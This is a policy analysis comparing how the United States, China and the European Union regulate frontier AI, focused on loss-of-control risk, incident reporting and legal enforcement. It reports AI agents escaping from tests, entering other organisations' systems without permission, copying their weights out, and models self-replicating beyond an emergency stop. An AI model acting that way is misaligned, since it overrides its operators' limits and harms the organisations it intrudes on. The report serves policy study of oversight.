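On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. It adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations.

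At its first meeting, the task force agreed to work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the president's science advisers will evaluate risks in these areas, and the task force will design a way for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Members did not discuss new laws.

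Clayton seems to want more than voluntary warnings. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said in a television interview. He rejected the idea that a company could escape blame because its AI agents had acted on their own, and the task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Mandatory reporting would restore part of Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, although that order required reports on training and tests before anything had gone wrong.

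According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also covers the consequences of excessive regulation. The outside participants include David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who has publicly dismissed the recent warnings. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that the force has no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Her point is hard to dispute, since Biden's order was revoked. Even so, the force has a deadline and a named task on model control, so under the wide reading, federal policy now reaches at least level 2 for loss of control.

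### Why Trump rejects the warnings

On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He said he worried instead that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win, and added that it was well ahead of China. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, by Sanger and Volz, reports the exchange and the arguments on both sides.

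Trump's supporters argue that if the United States slows down, China will take its place, and Americans will lose both the benefits of AI and their influence over how others use it. They also criticize the people giving the warnings. Sacks described an Anthropic employee's public resignation as part of a media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting heavy regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear.

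The strategic argument is a serious one, because a rule that binds only American companies would not restrict Chinese models. But it does not address the warnings that nobody may be able to control the most powerful systems, whoever builds them. An American lead might reduce that danger if the United States used the extra time for safety work, but the administration has not said that it would.

Both sides' motives are open to suspicion, though they are not evidence of whether the danger is real. Companies that warn of disaster may hope for rules that burden smaller rivals, while Huang's company earns more when others build AI faster.

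Critics of the administration point out that a government need not be sure of a danger before acting. Sanger and Volz recall the "1 percent doctrine" of Dick Cheney, vice president during the September 2001 attacks, who held that even a very small chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon called for action. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 per cent, well above the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The critics' argument would still hold at 1 per cent, but it doesn't settle which action to take. Cheney's doctrine also shows how a tiny probability can be used to justify almost any policy.

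Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University argues that when a technology improves exponentially, governments can respond only too early or too late, and that the chance to be early has passed. Some officials apparently agree that more needs to be done. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, said colleagues were afraid of getting ahead of the president, and technology executives had called Trump to get planned policies changed or dropped. If he is right, federal documents may understate the concern inside the government.

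### State laws on frontier AI

California was the first state with a law specifically on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests, but he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user.

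The table shows how SB 53 compares with similar laws and with a bill that failed in Utah.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
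| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Independent audits of AI systems | A framework for carrying out such audits | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
| Utah, HB 286 | The same two thresholds as SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and, for some chatbots, a child protection plan; report incidents within 15 days; let whistleblowers sue | Failed in the state Senate in 2026 |

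SB 53 is level 3 on loss of control because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Its enforceable duties are about openness. A developer must publish its safety framework and follow it, but does not need state approval before releasing a model. The maximum fine is modest, at about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and far less for the largest developers. New York's maximum is $3 million for a repeated violation.

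California's audit laws could fill a gap in the White House accord, which relies on auditors but lets the companies decide the auditors' qualifications and methods. Since most leading American AI companies are based in California, a state standard for auditors might become the national one.

### The fight over who makes the rules

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and withholding some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out the main legal objection, that a president cannot cancel state laws on his own authority.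 No court had ruled on that question by May 2026, when Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one after lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

Utah's bill is a clearer example of federal pressure because its author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican. It passed a state House committee without a dissenting vote. The White House then wrote to the state Senate majority leader, saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports, which the administration now asks companies for or is considering making mandatory.

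Supporters of a single national rule argue that complying with 50 different sets of duties would be costly, especially for small firms. CCIA, an industry association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure based on the association's own assumptions. The argument about small firms is also weak for the frontier laws, because a start-up will rarely train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

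At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep their powers over matters such as fraud and children's safety. He objected to freezing state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

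The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same computing threshold as California and Utah. Trahan introduced it in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. A more radical bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the creation of superintelligence, including any system capable of destroying humanity.

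The next Congress will be more open to regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, and much of the anger was about electricity bills, so the result is weak evidence of how many voters fear extinction. Trump could veto a bill, and 56 senators are well short of the 67 needed to override him. A federal law would therefore need his signature or many Republican votes, and his task force's recommendations in February may show whether he would sign one.

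## China: development plans and a separate safety framework

China's cabinet, the State Council, sets the country's aims for AI in development plans that are mainly about growth and contain little about loss of control. The detailed official account of AI's dangers comes from a standards committee. In the committee's technical document, Chinese experts describe AI seizing control from people more bluntly than most governments do, but Chinese law does not require companies to follow the document.

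### The development plans

The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Bareis and Katzenbach found that the plan presents AI as inevitable, much as the American, French and German documents do. Officials expected AI to change the structure of employment, unsettle law and ethics, and threaten privacy. They promised retraining for people in simple, repetitive jobs and for those who had lost work to AI. They also wanted to have a first set of AI laws and the capacity to assess and control the technology's safety by 2025.

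The 2017 plan also calls for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often means that a system does not depend on foreign suppliers, so the word alone is poor evidence that officials feared losing control of AI.

The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the whole economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) counts six "key actions" and eight "major support measures" in it, and notes that Chinese planners see the digital economy as the key to future growth. The State Council wants AI agents and other smart applications to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027. Safety is one of the eight support measures, and covers opaque models, false outputs, discrimination, and a system for warning of risks and responding to emergencies. Officials are also to steer innovation towards fields likely to create work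 and to assess the risks that AI applications pose to employment, but the policy sets no numerical target or deadline for that assessment.

China's current five-year plan, its fifteenth, runs from 2026 to 2030. Communist Party leaders published their recommendations for the plan in October 2025, calling for full implementation of AI Plus, better laws and ethical rules for AI, and stronger national security capabilities in AI and other new fields.

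China scores about 1 for loss of control on the narrow reading. The plans address security in general terms and do not single out terrorists who might use AI to build weapons. Employment just reaches level 2 because of the retraining and the risk assessments, but none of these documents imposes a new duty on employers who replace staff with AI.

### What the standards committee wrote

The committee, TC260, drafts many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. The last is that AI might become uncontrollable, which the committee put under "ethical risks", after discrimination and threats to the traditional social order. A year later, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released a second version with help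 from universities, laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, analyse the changes, and China Daily quotes the new text on loss of control. The wording developed as follows:

| Risk | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | AI "vying with humanity for control" after unexpected "leaps" in intelligence |
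| Misuse for weapons | AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" | "Extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" |
| Employment | AI "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" | "A significant decline in demand for traditional labor" |

The largest change is on employment, where the committee worried about people's attitudes and the social order in 2024 but described an economic loss to workers in 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that job losses now belong to a new class of "derivative" risks from the large-scale use of AI. The class also includes pressure on energy and other resources.

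Loss of control also moved up the order, and a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with it. The appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations" it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", in effect an emergency stop. This is only just specific enough for level 2, because the appendix does not specify who must install or test the stop. An emergency stop also works only if operators notice the problem in time and the system is still running where they can reach it. A model that had copied itself to other computers, as in the committee's own scenario, could keep running after the original was shut down.

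The proposals on weapons have a similar weakness. In both versions, the committee wants developers to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. In 2025 it also warned about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Filtering the training data would not be enough, because a terrorist could connect a model to papers outside that data. In the first version, the committee also proposed tracing how customers use AI systems. This might help when a service runs on the developer's own computers, but the developer cannot see how someone uses a model after downloading its weights.

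That gap is important because Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models. According to Sheehan and Singer, the second version contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from such models. It warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but proposes only to "strengthen" the assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

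### What "safety" includes

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The 26 risks listed in the 2024 framework include threats to "ideological security", "cognitive warfare" through fake news, and foreign restrictions on the supply of chips. A company that claims to employ 200 people on AI safety might therefore have all of them checking that its chatbot gives acceptable answers about the Communist Party, and none testing whether the model can copy itself. The party's national security doctrine gives first priority to political security, which above all means the security of the party's own rule.

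Even "loss of control" has several meanings. In 2024 the committee used it for AI in finance, energy or transport that fails because of misuse or an outside attack. In 2025 it also used the phrase for dangerous knowledge about weapons reaching people who might misuse it. Neither use requires an AI system to resist its operators. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre in Beijing, found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. Counting mentions of "safety" or "loss of control" across Chinese and American documents therefore combines different meanings.

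Officials also pair safety with development. TC260's 2024 principles put "equal emphasis on development and security", then "prioritize the innovative development of AI", then make preventing risks the "starting point and ultimate goal". An official could cite this list to support almost any decision. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a study of AI safety governance by a state research institute, explains the pairing in more practical terms. It describes AI Plus as a flywheel in which innovation and use drive each other, and argues that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" built into the wheel.

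This framing favours safety measures that let companies keep building, such as tests, technical standards and emergency switches. It leaves little room for deciding that a model is too dangerous to build. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

### Where the law applies

China's binding rules on AI mostly concern services for the public. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert the state. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. The measures are level 3 for political content and also contain binding provisions on privacy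 and discrimination.

Loss of control gets no comparable treatment. The measures exempt companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did, the measures would not have required any check beforehand. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening the monitoring and supervision of AI's risks, but leaves the content of any test to later rules.

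Emergency planning could help after an incident. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks that authorities should monitor and prepare for. Since November 2025, network operators in China have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That duty would probably cover an intrusion by a runaway agent if it did enough damage, but a laboratory that caught its model trying to escape might not have to report the attempt.

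Voluntary guidance can become binding faster in China than in the United States. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Labelling helps control fake news, already a goal of the party, so this is weaker evidence that standards on catastrophic risk will follow as quickly. Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI Governance, 2025*, predicted tighter control of human-like chatbots, and rules on them took effect that July. They also expected, with moderate confidence, a formal state-led safety framework that would cover advanced applications for as long as they are in use.

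### China's proposals to other countries

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Beijing uses for American export controls. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. That September it presented a plan at the United Nations for international cooperation on "AI+". Sheehan and Singer describe the plan as a rather vague call for other countries to follow China in spreading AI through their economies.

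These proposals appeal most to governments that want access to AI but have no frontier company. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared losing the race. They had an obvious interest in an explanation that flattered China, and the break-in at Hugging Face the same month gave both governments another reason to talk.

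Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the new organisation will represent China abroad while the Cyberspace Administration limits itself to domestic regulation. If so, Beijing's diplomatic texts are a poor guide to what its regulators will require of Chinese companies.

### The dialogue with the United States

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Later that year Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, describes this as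 the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries and adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and announced the details after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a further exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

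The texts are nearly identical apart from the name. The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). If officials took the American term literally, the channel would cover only AI far beyond human ability, which would have excluded every incident so far. Trump's order to use the new term for AI in general makes that reading unlikely.

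Deciding what counts as an incident is harder. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that the channel could be used when an AI agent gets into computers in either country without permission. He says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

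A channel could be valuable even if the two sides agree on little else. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. For example, if an American AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese analysts would see an intrusion from American servers. A quick call could prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the intrusion could make the same call and blame a runaway agent, so the caller would need to supply evidence, perhaps including technical records that neither country likes to share.

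On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted no illusions about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Since TC260 counts such restrictions among AI's safety risks, Chinese officials could fairly argue that a dialogue on risk should cover them. Washington, however, treats its technological lead as a protection.

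Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first applied this to "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major military actions", a much narrower promise. An autonomous drone that picks its own target in a skirmish might break the first version but not the second. Either version would go beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

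In the Chinese account of the meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His appeal is broader than Bessent's claim because it isn't limited to the armed forces, but it assigns no task to anyone. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session of the new dialogue in November. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December.

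### Concern, diplomacy or control

There is good evidence that some Chinese concern about loss of control is sincere. TC260's language became more specific between 2024 and 2025, and the committee added technical measures that a purely diplomatic text would not need. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, partly because the Cyberspace Administration released the second version during a domestic cybersecurity week and not at the UN meetings a week later. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, the last of which concerns existential risk.

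Other evidence suggests a diplomatic purpose. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an article in China's official science newspaper, closely links the first version to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Both versions came with an official English translation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry led the Chinese side in the earlier talks with the United States and seemed to treat AI partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks. Safety language also supports domestic control, since the rules that carry penalties mostly govern what a chatbot may say.

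These motives are compatible. A party that wants to control what citizens read has reason to fear AI that nobody can control, and a government can use a sincere worry to gain support abroad. Whether the warnings are sincere also matters less to other countries than whether Chinese developers must act on them. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 began to draft a standard on grading AI risks, which will be a useful test of this. The framework has five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". If regulators require a developer to test a model for self-replication and withhold it when the result falls in the top level, China will have a level 3 rule on loss of control. If the grades affect only paperwork, the warnings of 2024 and 2025 will still have no legal force.

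## The European Union: a binding law beside national strategies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of those models. Chinese regulators have yet to adopt this kind of rule. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. Most of the 27 member states also have their own AI strategies, but their governments could argue that these need not cover catastrophic risk because the EU is dealing with it.

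### What counts as a systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the Act's definition, which sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

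A recruitment tool that favours men would not meet the first condition, because much simpler software can have the same bias. A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen would meet it if only the most advanced models can do that.

Human extinction would harm society as a whole, so the definition covers it, but the Act does not separate it from lesser disasters. The reference to the market comes from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to regulate trade between member states. Samwald and colleagues go slightly further in the Code by including "permanently irreversible" changes among the features that can make a risk systemic. Irreversibility also distinguishes existential from catastrophic risk.

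Officials cannot easily tell in advance which models have high-impact capabilities, so they start with computing power. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, they presume that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics.

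The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This power matters because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The Commission is now reviewing the threshold. If it chose 10<sup>26</sup>, European and American rules would match, but models between the current threshold and 10<sup>26</sup> would lose their automatic classification.

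### The Code of Practice

The legal definition does not name any particular danger, but the Code of Practice does. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code to help companies comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it can use it to show compliance, while others must show compliance another way. The 21 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Alibaba are not signatories, but the Act applies to any model with systemic risk that they place on the European market.

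CSET points out that companies following the Code must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

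The definition of loss of control covers cases in which a model has no hostile intentions, such as a software fault that stops operators from shutting it down. Samwald and colleagues list possible causes, including deception, self-replication and AI that creates or improves other AI systems on its own. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute warned about the last of these, known as recursive self-improvement, in November 2026.

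Companies must also look for other systemic risks, using a longer list of examples. The list includes concentration of power and threats to democratic processes, economic security and the environment, but not unemployment. After analysing one of these examples, a company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. This is awkward for concentration of power, because a company may be assessing its own power.

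### Assessments and reports

A company that follows the Code first writes a safety framework, in which it defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Before releasing a model, the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

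For example, testers might find that a model copies itself to an outside server in 3 of 100 attempts. The company might decide that this puts the model in a tier it considers unacceptable, restrict the model's network access, and repeat the test. The weakness of this process is that the company itself decides what is acceptable. It must justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but a rival with laxer criteria might have released the same model without the new restriction.

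The company sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and, if no independent evaluator tested the model, why not. Officials don't have to approve the report before the release. If they think a company is acting in good faith, they may accept a shorter interim report and receive the rest up to 15 business days after the model goes on sale.

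After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

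The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may report an incident late without missing a deadline. A near miss does not require an incident report, but if it undermines the company's argument that the model is acceptably safe, the company must revise its report on the model and send the new version to the AI Office. The Code therefore places a clearer duty than Chinese law does on a company that catches its model trying to escape.

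### The first use of the powers

The duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million for each violation. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

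EU law therefore reaches level 3 on loss of control, as well as on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But so far the Commission has mainly used its powers to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

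Incidents over the summer prompted more questions from officials. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel, whose members include Bengio, to discuss incidents at several developers. A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary statements insufficient but had not established any breach of the Act.

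Some outlets called this an investigation, but Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that requests for information were the first step and that investigations could follow. The AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If so, tighter deadlines would not help much, because the reporting period would not yet have started.

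The Commission may also lack the legal power to punish anyone for these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Hardwareluxx explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the Act more broadly, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during a test, but that the Act starts to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

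That reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but it would not oblige a company to secure its tests beforehand. The Code partly fills this gap, because signatories promise to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. If a court sided with the lawyers, the two companies would have promised more than the Act requires, and it is doubtful whether the Commission could fine them for breaking the extra commitments.

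### What 22 strategies warned about

*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) examines 22 national AI strategies, 1,068 pages in all. The governments of 19 EU members, Norway and Iceland published them between September 2017 and February 2020. The findings about wording come from these documents. To check their interpretations, the researchers also interviewed three policy experts who had helped write strategies, and one researcher sat on three national drafting committees over six months.

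Bucher and colleagues identified three narratives that strategies use to win readers over. In the first, governments describe "good" AI as transparent, fair and useful to people, and "bad" AI as displacing them or invading their privacy. In the second, governments present AI as familiar and part of the national culture. Czech officials recalled that a Czech writer coined the word "robot", and Finnish officials pointed out that people already ask their phones for advice.

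The third narrative is meant to get people to act. Governments contrast fear with hope to make action seem urgent, then tell companies, teachers or ministries what to do. Within a few lines, the Belgian strategy moves from "exciting times" and more time for family to the risk of falling behind countries that are already investing. In this narrative, adopting AI quickly and responsibly is the way both to avoid what people fear and to achieve what they hope for.

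The researchers divided the fears into harm to people and falling behind, and several strategies contain both:

| Country | Harm to people | Falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Recruitment software that favours men for technical jobs | Other countries are already investing heavily |
| Czech Republic | Unemployment, inequality and discrimination | Loss of up to half of the added value, especially in the car industry |
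| Finland | Large-scale unemployment | Europe lags behind the United States and China |

Sweden's government came closest to naming a security risk when it warned that hostile use of AI could affect the functioning of democracy. None of the fears that Bucher and colleagues quote is about people losing control of an AI system. In their strategy, Italian officials even described "increasingly reduced if not absent human control" as a way to raise productivity. They presumably meant machines that work without supervision, which people might still be able to stop, but they didn't discuss when less human control might become a danger.

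Officials seem to have wanted to calm fear of the technology itself. One adviser complained of media "hysteria" about AI, and the second narrative makes the technology seem manageable by comparing it to the steam engine or factory robots. Another adviser recalled a president who based his country's rhetoric on the fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution. A government with that fear will want to speed up adoption, but it would have a reason to test first if it feared losing control.

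The team also ran software that rates the emotional tone of each sentence. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but negative ones recurred in most documents. Austria's and Iceland's strategies had relatively many, while Germany's was more neutral. This supports the claim that governments mix warnings with promises, but it can't show what they were warning about, since a sentence about lost exports and one about a runaway model might get the same score. Bucher and colleagues did not measure how readers felt, so the study doesn't show whether this style of persuasion worked.

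### Denmark and France

The Danish government wrote that AI should respect human dignity, cause no injury and not "unjustifiably place people in a worse position". It also wanted people to be able to trace and explain decisions made with AI. These principles deal with societal risk at level 1, because they don't specify who must act. The risk to the country described in the Danish strategy is economic. Private investment in AI was lower than in Finland, Norway and Sweden, which could make Danish businesses less competitive.

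A more dramatic passage in the French strategy contrasts the dream of freeing humanity from exhausting work with fears of "killer robots" and deep anxiety about misuse. It mentions a possible catastrophic risk, but it describes how people feel about AI and does not commit the government to anything. Bucher and colleagues use the passage to illustrate hope. Elsewhere, French officials noted with pride that France was among the top four countries in the world for publishing AI research.

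Neither government sets out a measure against catastrophe or loss of control in the passages that the study quotes. However, the researchers chose those passages to illustrate emotions, so it remains unknown whether either country's strategy contains specific provisions on catastrophic risk.

On the wide reading, Denmark and France both reach level 3 for loss of control, because the AI Act applies there whatever their national strategies contain. A member state with no AI strategy would get the same score, since it reflects what the EU has done.

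### Can governments leave it to Brussels?

There are good reasons to leave frontier models to the EU. Few companies make them, most of those companies are American, and a developer can ignore a small country more easily than a market of 27 countries. If every member state ran its own shutdown test, companies would have to pass 27 versions of the same test. National governments also have limited freedom to add requirements, since the Act sets common rules for the whole market. A Danish promise to license frontier models might therefore have no effect.

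This cannot explain why the strategies in the study leave out these risks, though. The most recent strategy dates from February 2020, and the Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. The proposal had no rules on systemic risk from general-purpose models. Negotiators added those rules later, so officials writing in 2018 or 2019 could not have been relying on them.

Governments also wrote at length about subjects that the EU already regulated. The Dutch strategy, for example, gave privacy a prominent place even though the EU had adopted its data protection law in 2016. If officials had left out subjects the EU was responsible for, privacy should have been among the first to go. They more likely left out loss of control because they did not think it important or did not think of it at all.

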